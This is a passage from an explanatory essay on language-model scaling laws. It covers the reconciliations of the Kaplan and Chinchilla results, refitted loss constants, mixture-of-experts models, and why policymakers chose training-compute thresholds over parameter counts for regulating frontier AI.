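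Matching the learning rate decay to each run, the step that Hoffmann and colleagues had stressed, moved the exponent only from 0.60 to 0.57. The exponent in the last row of the table is 0.50, with no decay at all. Choosing the batch size, the learning rate and one other optimiser setting separately for each model size closed the remaining gap. With a fixed batch of half a million tokens, the best runs for small models had lasted only a few hundred updates. Decay has little effect on the best split between model size and data, but it did lower the loss substantially, and more so at larger budgets.

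Together, these experiments used only about 3 × 10²¹ FLOP, as much as the largest single budget in DeepMind's fixed-budget experiment. Porian and colleagues also tuned their optimiser on runs of 20 tokens per parameter, which could have favoured that ratio, but they checked and judged the effect small. Extrapolating the results of their final set-up to Chinchilla's compute gives an estimated optimal model size within 15% of Chinchilla's.

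*Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* reached a similar answer mostly by algebra. It rewrote DeepMind's loss formula in terms of non-embedding parameters and simulated 20 models in the size range used in 2020, from 790 parameters to 1.58 billion. With DeepMind's constants, the exponent was 0.74, almost exactly the figure Kaplan and colleagues published. In a transformer of fixed proportions, the embeddings grow with the width and everything else with its cube. The embeddings' share therefore shrinks as models get larger, from half of a model with about 20 million total parameters to a negligible part of a very large one.

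The paper also reports a test on five real models with fewer than 5 million parameters. The same runs gave an exponent of 0.49 with all parameters counted and 0.74 without the embeddings. Switching from the 2020 style of schedule to the 2022 style raised the exponent from 0.46 to 0.49, although DeepMind's explanation implied that it should fall.

The two reconciliations differ on how much of the 0.73 is due to the counting error alone. Porian and colleagues reproduced the figure, at 0.72, with both the counting error and the long warm-up. Both reconciliations trace it to problems that are serious in small models and fade in large ones, so DeepMind's second explanation was closer to the truth than its first.

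### The corrected formula

The inconsistency within the 2022 paper turned out to be a fitting error. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, worked from a published graph in which each dot is a training run. They extracted the dots from the graphics file, reading model size and compute from each dot's position and loss from its colour, to within about 0.01. This recovered 245 of the more than 400 runs. They set aside five with extremely little text per parameter and oddly high losses, and fitted the same equation to the other 240:

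L(N, D) = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

The table compares these constants with DeepMind's, which appear with extra digits in comments in the paper's source file. The last row gives the exponent for the best number of parameters.

| Constant | DeepMind's fit | Refit | Standard error of refit |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | 1.6934 | 1.8172 | 0.03 |
| A | 406.4 | 482.01 | 124.58 |
| B | 410.7 | 2085.43 | 1293.23 |
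| α | 0.3392 | 0.3478 | 0.02 |
| β | 0.2849 | 0.3658 | 0.02 |
| a | 0.454 | 0.5126 | 0.02 |

The first clue had been how narrow DeepMind's confidence intervals were. The 80% interval for the exponent *a* ran from 0.454 to 0.455, about 50 times narrower than the one Besiroglu and colleagues obtained from 240 runs. Uncertainty shrinks with the square root of the number of runs, so an interval that narrow would have needed about 2,500 times as many runs, or 600,000.

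One of the 2022 paper's lead authors then confirmed the cause. The team had averaged the fitting error over all runs instead of adding it up, which made the values so small that the fitting program stopped before it reached the best constants. The repeated fits behind the confidence intervals also stopped early, so the constants barely moved from their starting values and looked extremely certain. Rounding introduced further error, because printing β as 0.28 instead of 0.2849 increases the data term by about 13% at 100 billion tokens.

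The refit agrees with DeepMind's other two methods. For Gopher's compute, the new constants give an optimum of 72 billion parameters and 1.3 trillion tokens, very close to the actual Chinchilla. The suggestion that a 40-billion-parameter model might have beaten Chinchilla came from the faulty fit.

The new constants also reduce Chinchilla's predicted advantage over Gopher from 0.056 under the printed constants to 0.026, with a loss of 1.974 for Chinchilla and 2.000 for Gopher. Gopher's loss from limited text falls from 0.251 to 0.132, but more text would still help it far more than more parameters would. Chinchilla's losses from limited size and limited text are nearly equal, at 0.081 and 0.075.

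Some of the refitted constants are very uncertain. The standard error of B is more than half of B. When Besiroglu and colleagues put the five outliers back, B rose to 12,530 and β to 0.452, but a stayed at 0.512. Different sets of constants can fit the data about equally well and still give the same answer for how fast parameters should grow with compute.

### Errors in the parameter counts

Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, found a discrepancy in the parameter counts DeepMind listed for 50 models. The usual transformer formula, applied to the depth, width and other dimensions DeepMind listed for each model, gives a different count for all 50, by 7.4% on average and by up to 15.2%. A formula with five weight matrices in each attention layer instead of the usual four matches DeepMind's count for 44 of the models.

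The discrepancy has little effect. Schaeffer and colleagues refitted the loss formula with each version of the counts, and the best ratio stayed near 20 tokens per parameter every time. They then distorted the counts on purpose to see what it would take to change the result:

- Multiplying every count by the same factor changed the best ratio, but the ratio still did not vary with compute.
- Adding or subtracting a fixed number of parameters made the ratio rise or fall with compute. At the extremes, about 40 million either way, α ranged from 0.20 to 0.48. With β at its refitted value, that would put the exponent for parameters anywhere from 0.65 to 0.43.
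- Stretching or compressing the range of sizes had a similar effect.
- Random noise mostly widened the uncertainty, though it also raised the ratio.

Kaplan and colleagues did roughly the same thing as subtracting a fixed number when they omitted embeddings, and this skews the result in the direction they reported. Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that developers can keep relying on the Chinchilla guidance. Their tests support that conclusion for errors in counting parameters, but they all reuse DeepMind's runs, so they cannot show whether the ratio holds for other text or architectures.

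### Parabolas and rival fits

The fixed-budget method had looked like the safest of the three, and many laboratories adopted it. It fits a parabola to loss against model size, but the parabola only approximates the true curve. Czech, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2*, generated noise-free data from DeepMind's formula and applied the method to it. The exponent came out right, but the best model size was slightly wrong at every budget. When α and β differ, the loss curve is steeper on one side of its minimum than on the other, which shifts the parabola's lowest point by the same factor at every budget. For DeepMind's formula, the error is a few per cent if the sizes tested run from a sixteenth of the best size to 16 times it, and much less over a narrower range.

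Results can be worse in real experiments, because the model sizes tested are often not centred on the best one. Czech and colleagues reanalysed the runs that Meta used to plan Llama 3, a 405-billion-parameter model trained with 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Fitting parabolas gave a recommended token count about 60% higher than fitting the loss formula directly. Following that recommendation would waste 6.5% of the compute, or about $1.4 million. After the team removed badly centred and nearly flat curves, the two methods almost agreed. On DeepMind's data, the same filtering reduced the waste from 38% to 12.5% of the budget, so the methods still disagree somewhat there.

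An error of 60% in the number of tokens raises the loss only slightly because, for a fixed amount of compute, loss changes little near the best ratio of tokens to parameters. With the refitted constants and Chinchilla's compute, a model half Chinchilla's size trained on twice as much text (80 tokens per parameter) has a predicted loss only 0.005 higher. Doubling the model and halving the text (5 tokens per parameter) raises the predicted loss by about 0.004. Small errors in measured loss can therefore shift the apparent best ratio a long way.

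Forecasts of the loss itself also depend on which well-fitting constants are used. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, searched for alternative constants that matched the data at least as well as those from the standard fitting procedure. They used four real sets of training runs, including DeepMind's, and extended each fit to 300 times the largest compute in the data. The alternatives differed by a factor of 14 to 146 in how much compute they predicted a given loss would require.

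Part of that spread comes from poor fitting, since the standard procedure's error was 2% to 180% above the minimum possible. But better fitting does not remove the problem. On artificial data, Mlodozeniec and Frei showed that two fits within 1% of the best possible one could still differ 75-fold. They compared models at a fixed 20 tokens per parameter, so their result is little evidence about the best way to split compute between parameters and data. It does mean that the refitted constants give only a rough estimate of the loss for a run far larger than DeepMind's experiments.

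### Equal growth and the number 20

For transformers trained on text, the claim that parameters and tokens should grow at similar rates has held up well. The exponent for parameters is 0.51 in the refit of DeepMind's data, 0.50 and 0.52 in the tuned experiments of Porian and colleagues, and 0.46 in Meta's analysis for Llama 3. Google also found roughly equal growth when it developed PaLM 2. The highest figure, still well below 0.73, is the 0.58 that the Chinese company DeepSeek reported on OpenWebText2. Porian and colleagues got 0.52 on the same collection and suspect that DeepSeek had to repeat some of the text.

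The claim is weaker outside text. For two multimodal models, Czech and colleagues list ratios of β to α that imply exponents of about 0.61 and 0.66. Developers following these exponents would put more of any extra compute into parameters than into data.

The figure of 20 training tokens per parameter is much less secure, because it depends on the models, the text, the tokeniser and the amount of compute. If the optimal parameter count grows as compute to the power of 0.46, a thousand times more compute raises the best ratio of tokens to parameters by a factor of 1.7. If the exponent is 0.58, the same increase cuts the ratio to about a third.

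The training text seems to matter too. DeepSeek found that better text favours fewer tokens per parameter. The MiniCPM paper, which describes a family of small models, reported a higher ratio than DeepMind's and credited improvements in model design since 2022. Porian and colleagues used most of the same improvements and still got 11 to 22 tokens per parameter, so that explanation is doubtful and the disagreement remains unresolved.

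DeepMind's own data leave the best ratio of training tokens to parameters uncertain for very large runs. For runs of 10²⁶ FLOP or more, Besiroglu and colleagues' refit was consistent with anything from 4 to 40 tokens per parameter. At 10²⁶ FLOP, the low end implies a model with 2 trillion parameters and the high end one with 650 billion.

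## Parameters and operations compared as guides to capability

The refitted formula from Besiroglu and colleagues gives a way to check whether parameter count or training compute, taken alone, would have been the better guide to which large language model was best in 2022. The table applies the formula to four models. Compute is 6ND, and the last column gives the lowest loss that the formula allows for that much compute, at the best split between parameters and tokens.

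| Model | Parameters | Training compute (FLOP) | Predicted loss | Lowest loss for that compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.2 × 10²³ | 2.009 | 1.992 |
| Gopher | 280 billion | 5.0 × 10²³ | 2.000 | 1.978 |
| MT-NLG | 530 billion | 8.6 × 10²³ | 1.995 | 1.964 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 5.9 × 10²³ | 1.974 | 1.974 |

The model with 530 billion parameters comes out worse than the one with 70 billion. The standard error of 0.03 on E, the loss that no model can avoid, is large next to the gaps between the models, but it does not affect the comparison because E is the same for all four. DeepMind's original constants give the same order.

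In the six possible pairings of the four models, the larger model has the lower predicted loss only three times, and Chinchilla is in all three exceptions. The model trained with more compute has the lower predicted loss in every pair except MT-NLG and Chinchilla. The sample is tiny, though, and Gopher and Chinchilla are so close in compute that another way of counting operations could reverse their order. Ranking the models by number of training tokens would have correctly put Chinchilla first but wrongly put MT-NLG last.

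### Why parameter count used to work

Before Chinchilla, most developers trained their models on about 300 billion tokens, whatever the model's size. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* lists eight versions of GPT-3, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, all trained on that many tokens. When the number of tokens is fixed, training compute is proportional to parameter count, so ranking the models by either gives the same order. Parameter count was a good guide to capability as long as it tracked compute in this way.

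Chinchilla was trained on almost five times as much text as the other models, a difference that parameter count doesn't reflect. Training compute does, because it is roughly proportional to the number of parameters times the number of training tokens, and increasing either lowers the loss. According to the formula, a model trained on only 300 billion tokens would need 2.2 trillion parameters to match Chinchilla's predicted loss. That is 31 times as many parameters as Chinchilla has, and it would take nearly seven times as much compute. Since the two models would have the same predicted loss, both measures would be misleading, but compute would be much less so.

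### How compute limits the loss

Compute also sets a limit on how good a model can be. Putting the best N and D for each budget into the formula makes the size term and the data term shrink at the same rate, as C to the power −αβ/(α+β). With the refitted constants, the lowest possible loss is:

L_min(C) = 1.817 + 0.1425 × (10²⁴/C)^0.178

Ten times more compute therefore removes about a third of the avoidable loss (the part above 1.817). According to the formula, no choice of N and D with the same total compute gives a lower loss than this curve.

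A model can easily do worse than the lowest loss predicted for its training compute, because a developer can waste operations. With the best split between parameters and training data, reaching MT-NLG's predicted loss of 1.995 would have taken only 2.9 × 10²³ FLOP, about a third of what Microsoft and Nvidia used and slightly less than OpenAI used for GPT-3. By the same calculation, half of Gopher's compute was wasted. Chinchilla's predicted loss is almost exactly the lowest for its compute.

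Parameter count also sets a limit, since the size term never disappears, but the limit is so loose that it rules out very little. With unlimited text, a 70-billion-parameter model would approach a loss of 1.899. A developer who split compute optimally between parameters and text would need 2.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP to reach that loss, about 40 times the compute used to train Chinchilla.

A cut-off based on parameter count can miss the most capable models. In 2022, a cut-off at 100 billion parameters would have caught GPT-3, Gopher and MT-NLG but missed Chinchilla, the best of the four. A cut-off based on compute can catch an inefficiently trained model that is worse than some of those below the line, as it would with MT-NLG if the line were at 7 × 10²³ FLOP. But every model below the line has a loss above the minimum that the formula gives for that amount of compute, provided that its developer used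 the training method the formula describes.

### Equal compute, different results

The Chinchilla experiment is awkward evidence for compute as a measure of capability. DeepMind deliberately trained Chinchilla with the same compute as Gopher, and Chinchilla still scored nearly 8 points higher on MMLU. Someone who knew only the FLOP figures would have expected equal scores. If the experiment shows that size does not determine capability, it also shows that compute does not.

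A comparison at equal compute cannot provide evidence that compute predicts capability, so Gopher and Chinchilla alone show at most that both N and D matter. Evidence that compute predicts capability has to come from runs with different amounts of compute. Hoffmann and colleagues also did such runs, using nine fixed compute budgets, and the best model at each budget had a lower loss than the best at the budget below.

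Defenders of compute can reply that developers stopped making models as oversized as Gopher once they knew about the mistake. If everyone splits compute near the optimum, then parameters (N) and training tokens (D) both follow from compute (C), and C alone predicts the loss. The split does not have to be exact. According to the refitted formula, a model twice the best size for its compute wastes about 16% of the operations. The waste is nearly half at four times the best size, which is about where Gopher was, and 82% at ten times. Compute varies by factors of thousands between models, so an error of 16% hardly matters, and even a factor of two is tolerable for a rough ranking.

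Meta's experience with Llama 3 supports this reply. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta trained small models with 6 × 10¹⁸ to 10²² FLOP and extrapolated to its planned budget of 3.8 × 10²⁵. The result was a recommended size of 402 billion parameters, trained on 16.55 trillion tokens. Meta also noticed that the curves of loss against model size became flatter near their lowest points as the budget grew, so the exact size mattered less. It settled on 405 billion parameters. (The refitted formula behaves in the same way. Doubling the best size raises the loss less than half as much at Llama's compute as at Chinchilla's, although the share of compute wasted stays the same.)

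Meta then used compute to forecast a test score. It first related training compute to the probability that its small models assigned to the correct answers on ARC Challenge, a set of science questions. It then related that probability to the share of questions answered correctly, adding data from its older Llama 2 models. The 405-billion-parameter model used almost four orders of magnitude more compute than the largest of the small runs, yet the forecast of its score was only slightly too low. Compute predicted the score well, but this result comes from one developer that used one architecture and one mix of training text and aimed for the compute-optimal size.

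Many developers now train models on far more text than the compute-optimal amount because that makes them cheaper to run, so parameter count and the amount of training data no longer follow from training compute. Developers also use different training methods. Heim and Koessler, who favour compute thresholds, say compute is tied to capability "for a given model architecture and training algorithm". They describe how compute correlates with loss, loss with capabilities, and capabilities with risk. None of these correlations is perfect, so they call compute a very crude proxy for risk.

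### How well compute predicts scores in practice

*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) measured how much the method matters by estimating how models' scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, depended on training compute (calculated as 6ND), release period and developer. It covered 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025.

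Ten times as much compute raised the log-odds of a correct answer by 0.79, which would take a model from 50% to about 69%. But differences in compute explained only 32% of the variation in scores across all the models. Even after allowing for the developer and the release period, a model at the 10th percentile of efficiency would have needed 41 times as much compute to match one at the 90th. That is a large spread for a measure meant to sort models by capability, though much smaller than the spread in compute itself, where models at the 95th percentile used 1,321 times as much as those at the 5th.

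Compute is a better guide to capability at the top of the range, where Mertens and colleagues attribute 80% to 90% of the best models' performance to it. This figure is not directly comparable with the 32%, which describes differences among hundreds of models. The higher figure comes from splitting the score of a single leading model into parts, first for Llama 2 70B and then for OpenAI's GPT-4.5. OpenAI has not published GPT-4.5's parameter or token count, so its compute is an outside estimate.

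The study therefore suggests that the highest scores have required very high compute, but that compute is a weak guide to how ordinary models score. This is consistent with the idea that compute limits how capable a model can be. The study does not settle whether compute is a better guide than parameter count, because the regression has no separate term for model size.

### Mixture-of-experts models

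Parameter count is also ambiguous for mixture-of-experts models, because the total can be 30 or more times the number used for each token. Hoffmann and colleagues avoided the issue by comparing only dense models. If they had included mixture-of-experts models, the largest on their list would have been Google's Switch Transformer, which they give as 1.7 trillion parameters, more than three times the size of MT-NLG. They also cited evidence that the advantage of mixture-of-experts designs shrinks in very large models, though they suspected that this evidence underestimated the advantage.

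Since then, the design has become common among the largest openly available models. The table compares several of them with the dense Llama 3.1 405B. Compute is calculated as 6ND, where N is the number of active parameters. *Parameters vs FLOPs* (2025) found this to be a good estimate for this type of model.

| Model | Year | Total parameters | Active parameters | Training tokens | Training compute (FLOP) |
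|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2024 | 405 billion | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10²⁵ |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2024 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ |
| Trinity Large | 2026 | 400 billion | 13 billion | 17 trillion | 1.3 × 10²⁴ |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 2026 | 284 billion | 13 billion | 32 trillion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 2026 | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10²⁴ |

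Trinity Large, from the American company Arcee AI, has almost the same total number of parameters as Llama, but Llama's training took about 29 times as much compute. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) also covers a smaller model with 26 billion parameters, of which 3 billion are active. A law that referred to the number of parameters would have to specify total or active parameters. Neither choice is obviously right, since the total reflects how much the model can store and the active count reflects how much it computes.

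DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1 405B show how far apart the measures can be. DeepSeek's model is 1.7 times larger by total parameters and 11 times smaller by active ones, and its training took about 12 times less compute. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) compares the two after pretraining only, with DeepSeek running all the tests itself:

| Test | Llama 3.1 405B | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|
| Loss on the Pile (bits per byte, lower is better) | 0.542 | 0.548 |
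| MMLU | 84.4 | 87.1 |
| MMLU-Pro | 52.8 | 64.4 |
| MATH (competition problems) | 49.0 | 61.6 |
| HumanEval (short programs) | 54.9 | 65.2 |
| RACE, harder level (reading comprehension) | 56.8 | 51.3 |
| Natural Questions | 41.5 | 40.0 |

Llama and DeepSeek-V3 have nearly equal losses, but DeepSeek-V3 is well ahead in mathematics and programming. Active parameter count is a very poor predictor of these results. Total parameter count points in the right direction on most of the tests, but partly by luck, since by the same reasoning Trinity Large would be about as good as Llama. Training compute is also a poor predictor, because anyone relying on it would have expected Llama to win easily.

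### A limit that moves

Part of the explanation is that mixture-of-experts models and dense models can reach different losses with the same training compute. *Parameters vs FLOPs* compares models trained with different degrees of sparsity, meaning the share of parameters not used for each token. At a fixed amount of compute, sparser models reached a lower loss. As sparsity increased, the best total number of parameters rose, while the best number used per token fell. A sparser model has more parameters in which to store what it learns, and because each token takes fewer operations, it can train on more text with the same compute.

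*Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (2026) found the same pattern at all five compute budgets it examined. The curve L_min(C) from the refitted formula is therefore a limit for dense transformers trained with DeepMind's methods and text. A developer with a better design can reach a lower loss without more compute.

Total parameter count is still some guide to capability. *Towards Principled Design of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models under Memory and Inference Constraints* (2026) found that loss generally fell as a power law in the total count, but varied widely among models with similar totals. At a fixed total, activating more experts lowered the loss. This is consistent with the finding that sparser models are better, because the other two papers held compute constant, whereas activating more of the same model uses more compute.

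Newer DeepSeek models show how quickly the method can change. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) compares V4-Flash with the older V3.2, a further-trained version of V3 with the same 671 billion parameters. V4-Flash has less than half the total parameters and about a third of the active ones, and it took less compute to train. Ranking the two models by any of these three measures would have put V3.2 ahead, but V4-Flash scored higher on 17 of the 24 tests. DeepSeek credits improvements in the architecture, training data and optimisation.

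Every measure correctly ranks V4-Pro above V4-Flash. The two models came out together and were trained on almost the same amount of text, but V4-Pro is larger on both parameter counts and took nearly four times the compute. It scored higher on 22 of the 24 tests, with its widest lead on factual knowledge. On SimpleQA Verified, a test of short factual questions, it scored 55.2% to V4-Flash's 30.1%. DeepSeek attributes V4-Flash's weaker knowledge to its smaller size, which is plausible, but V3.2 scored only 28.3% with more than twice as many parameters as V4-Flash.

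Parameter counts are becoming harder to define. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a model with 552 billion parameters in its main network and another 196 billion in a memory module called Engram. The model looks up only a small part of Engram at a time. It uses 8 billion parameters per token when reading a prompt and 16 billion when writing an answer, so its size could be given as 8, 16, 552 or 748 billion. Training compute is less ambiguous. Training requires a prediction at each position in the text, so the 16 billion figure should apply. With 45 trillion tokens, that makes about 4.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, less than half of V4-Pro's total.

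A measure that predicted loss perfectly could still rank models wrongly by their ability on tasks. V4.1-Flash had a lower loss than V4-Pro on all of DeepSeek's held-out texts, but it scored 42.3% on SimpleQA Verified, 13 points below V4-Pro.

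## How operation counts entered governance proposals

In 2019 OpenAI used parameter count to decide how cautiously to publish GPT-2, the predecessor of GPT-3. When it announced the model in *Better language models and their implications* (2019), it published only the smallest of four versions. It feared that people would use the largest, which had 1.5 billion parameters, to write misleading news, impersonate others online or automate abuse and spam.

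OpenAI released the other versions from smallest to largest, in May, August and November 2019. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) explained that performance tends to improve with model size, so this order let the company study each version before releasing a more capable one. In its May update, OpenAI judged the second version riskier than the smallest but "substantially lower" in risk than the largest.

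Parameter count worked well for this purpose because OpenAI was comparing versions of one model, trained on the same collection of web pages. Ranking them by training compute would probably have given the same order. However, OpenAI later revised the counts for the three smaller versions from 117, 345 and 762 million parameters to 124, 355 and 774 million.

OpenAI never set a parameter count above which a model would be too dangerous to publish, and size was only one consideration. It also looked at how easily different users could produce coherent text, whether anyone was misusing the published versions, and how soon others could build an equivalent. Students at Brown University published a similar model during the staged release. By November other developers had released larger models, but OpenAI kept to its original plan in order to provide a test case of a full staged release. Solaiman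 wrote in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) that the approach had sparked debate but still had supporters.

### Measuring compute before Chinchilla

OpenAI argued for training compute as a measure of AI progress in *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* (2018), better known as "AI and Compute", nine months before it announced GPT-2. It attributed progress to better algorithms, more data and more compute, and said that the first two were difficult to track but compute was "unusually quantifiable". It chose the total compute used to train a single model, rather than the speed of a chip or the capacity of a data centre, because it considered that total "the number most likely to correlate to how powerful our best models are".

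OpenAI's analysis aimed to estimate each system's training compute to within a factor of two or three. For AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012, OpenAI counted the operations in the design and got 0.0054 petaflop/s-days. It also multiplied the training time by the speed of the chips, assuming 33% utilisation, and got 0.0058. Training compute grew about 300,000-fold between AlexNet and AlphaGo Zero, a system that plays the board game Go. AI Impacts' *Trend in compute used in training for headline AI results* (2018) records OpenAI's original estimate that compute in the largest training runs was doubling every 3.5 months.

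OpenAI used training compute to compare image classifiers, translation systems and game-playing programs on one graph. Their parameter counts would have been much harder to compare, because a system that plays millions of games against itself can use enormous compute to train a fairly small network.

At about the same time, OpenAI was using training compute to track the whole field and parameter count to order the four versions of GPT-2. Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez wrote the compute analysis, and both also contributed to the GPT-2 posts.

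OpenAI used its compute analysis to urge governments to prepare for rapid increases in capability, but did not recommend restrictions. It later suggested that governments fund more academic research because some kinds of AI research were becoming very expensive.

In *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020), Brundage, Avin and colleagues asked how outsiders could check what developers say about the safety, security, fairness and privacy of their systems. Their question matters for choosing a measure because a rule is easier to enforce if someone other than the developer can check the number. Heim and Koessler later cited the report when they argued that verified compute figures could support commitments between companies or even states.

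In January 2022 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy research group in Washington, published *AI and Compute*, which built on OpenAI's 2018 figures. The report observed that the newest leading model often differs from earlier ones only in its larger network and the more powerful computers behind it.

A month later, Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022) published training compute figures for 123 milestone systems in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*. They called compute "a quantifiable proxy for the progress of ML research". In support, they cited Kaplan and colleagues' scaling laws and the computer scientist Richard Sutton's 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson", among other sources. Sutton argues that general methods that take advantage of growing computing power win in the long run.

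When DeepMind published the Chinchilla paper in March 2022, researchers had been using training compute as a measure of AI progress for almost four years. None of this earlier work proposed a number of operations above which a legal rule should apply.

### Inspecting the chips

A year after the Chinchilla paper, Shavit (2023) asked in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* how a government could check that nobody was secretly training a large model in breach of domestic law or an international treaty. Shavit compared the task to nuclear inspections.

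The proposed scheme has three parts. Software built into AI chips would occasionally save a fingerprint of whatever part of a model was in the chip's memory. Developers would keep records of each training run, and inspectors could check whether that run would have produced those fingerprints. Governments would track who owned the chips, so that nobody could build up a hidden stock, and inspectors would then examine a random sample of the chips.

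Inspectors could use this scheme to enforce rules about training data, training methods or test scores as well as compute. But the amount of compute determines which runs they are likely to find. Training a large model takes hundreds or thousands of specialised chips running for weeks or months, which are difficult to hide. The model's size is harder to see because a single chip holds only a slice of the parameters, and an inspector who reads that slice cannot tell how many others there are without the developer's records.

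Shavit left the threshold open and called it H, the number of operations above which a run counts as large. Suppose there are ten million chips in the world, each as fast as Nvidia's H100 and saving a fingerprint every ten days on average. Inspectors want a 90% chance of discovering a forbidden run within 30 days of its end. Shavit's formula then simplifies to roughly:

chip inspections per year ≈ 7.6 × 10²⁹ / H

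A run with ten times as many operations therefore needs only a tenth as many inspections. The table gives Shavit's results for three real models and three hypothetical ones trained by the Chinchilla rule.

| Training run | Operations (FLOP) | H100 chips to finish in a year | Inspections per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 3.14 × 10²³ | 10 | 2,430,000 |
| Chinchilla | 5.76 × 10²³ | 19 | 1,330,000 |
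| PaLM | 2.56 × 10²⁴ | 82 | 299,000 |
| 280 billion parameters, projected | 9.9 × 10²⁴ | 314 | 77,200 |
| 1 trillion parameters, projected | 1.27 × 10²⁶ | 4,030 | 6,020 |
| 10 trillion parameters, projected | 1.3 × 10²⁸ | 412,000 | 58 |

Shavit concluded that monitoring would be practical for runs of about 10²⁵ FLOP or more. With chips three times faster than the H100, finding such runs anywhere in the world would take about 232,000 chip inspections a year. If each inspector checked 1,000 chips a year, that would require 232 inspectors, slightly fewer than the 280 the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021.

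The 10²⁵ figure reflects what inspectors could detect, not the point at which models become dangerous. Shavit wrote that regulators should set thresholds according to the capabilities that training produces, but that scaling laws could not yet predict those capabilities reliably.

The last three rows use the Chinchilla paper's projected compute for models of those sizes. Training a trillion-parameter model on the customary 300 billion tokens instead would take only 1.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. By the simplified formula, finding that model would require around 425,000 inspections a year, compared with 6,020 for a model of the same size trained by the Chinchilla rule.

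For a given level of capability, however, the Chinchilla result makes training runs harder to find, because better-planned training uses less compute. A developer who split compute optimally could have reached MT-NLG's predicted loss with about a third of its operations, and inspectors would have needed about three times as many checks to find the run. On balance, the Chinchilla result does not clearly help or hurt this kind of monitoring.

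### An example threshold of 10²⁶

In July 2023, *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2023) suggested a specific operation count. Its 24 authors came from AI companies, universities and policy institutes, and included Shavit and Miles Brundage, who had worked on the GPT-2 release. They wanted governments to regulate "frontier AI", meaning highly capable general-purpose models that could threaten public safety.

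Some of the proposed rules would apply during development, so a developer would need to know in advance whether a planned model was covered. This favoured a definition based on how the developer intended to build the model over one based on testing the finished model. But there was no rigorous way to tell from the plans whether a model would be dangerous.

One option was to cover any general-purpose model trained with more than a set amount of compute, "for example, 10²⁶ FLOP". This was probably more than any developer had used at the time, and Anderljung and colleagues estimated that the compute alone would cost around $100 million or more. They did not firmly recommend this definition, but they argued that it was simple and objective, that developers could apply it before training, and that anyone who could afford so much compute could probably also afford to comply. They also suggested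 exempting models below the threshold, so that small and academic developers would know they were not covered.

A fixed threshold for training operations has two problems. First, as algorithms improve, developers can build more capable models with the same number of operations, so the models that fall below the threshold gradually become more dangerous. A formula could lower the threshold over time, much as some laws adjust sums of money for inflation. Second, someone could take an openly released model from just below the threshold and train it further. Regulators could address this by setting some minimal requirements for open releases at one or two orders of magnitude below the threshold.

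The main alternative Anderljung and colleagues considered was to regulate models expected to be more capable than any that had already proved safe. They thought this would be hard to apply, because a model trained with less compute or data can still be more capable than another if its algorithm or training text is better. They did not discuss a threshold based on parameter count.

### Why compute rather than parameters

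Heim and Koessler compared compute with its alternatives in much more detail in 2024, after the EU and the United States had adopted compute thresholds. They argued that compute should serve as a first filter to pick out models for closer study, and that the results of that study should determine most of the safety measures. They described 10²⁴ to 10²⁵ operations as below the frontier of the time, 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ as at the frontier, and 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ as above it. They did not recommend a single level, and a regulator could choose among these ranges according to how cautious it wanted to be.

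Some governance proposals would count only the operations used in pretraining. One reason was that existing scaling laws relate a model's performance to its pretraining compute, and there was no comparable evidence for a total that included later stages. Another was that many companies fine-tune the same model repeatedly and would have to recalculate the total each time if fine-tuning counted.

Heim and Koessler gave six reasons for using compute:

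- More compute tends to mean lower loss, greater capabilities and greater risk.
- Developers can calculate it cheaply from a model's specifications or from hardware use.
- With a given architecture and algorithm, a developer cannot reduce it without making the model less capable.
- Developers can estimate it before training.
- Cloud companies and other outsiders can verify it without seeing trade secrets.
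- It follows cost, so a high threshold leaves small developers out.

Renting chips for 10²⁵ operations was estimated to cost about $7 million, and for 10²⁶ about $70 million, assuming a low price per hour.

Most of these reasons would hold even if nobody had discovered the Chinchilla rule. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, an article in *The George Washington Journal of Law & Technology*, gives a similar list of six advantages. One is that compute corresponds to performance. The other five are that compute is essential for training, that it is objective, that developers can estimate it beforehand, that others can verify it afterwards, and that a threshold can spare small companies and academics. On this explanation, regulators chose compute mainly because it is convenient.

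Convenience is a good explanation for why they preferred compute to capability tests, which need a trained model. It is less good at explaining why they preferred it to parameter count, which developers also know in advance and can simply count. Heim and Koessler rated the main inputs to training as follows:

| Feature | Parameters | Amount and quality of data | Training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
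| Correlation with risk | Low to medium | Medium | Medium |
| Ease of measurement | High | Medium | High |
| Difficulty of circumvention | Medium | Medium to high | High |
| Measurable before training | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Verifiable by outsiders | High | Medium to high | High |
| Correlation with cost | Medium to high | Medium to high | High |

In these preliminary judgements, parameters and compute tie on three of the six features, including two that people often give as reasons for choosing compute. Compute does better overall because it tracks risk and cost more closely and is harder to manipulate.

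The case against parameter count rested on two techniques. A mixture-of-experts design can greatly increase the number of parameters without a matching increase in capability. Pruning, which removes parameters after training, can reduce the number without making the model much worse, so a developer could use it to get under a legal limit. The main objection to using training data as the measure was that quality matters as well as quantity, and there is no standard way to measure quality.

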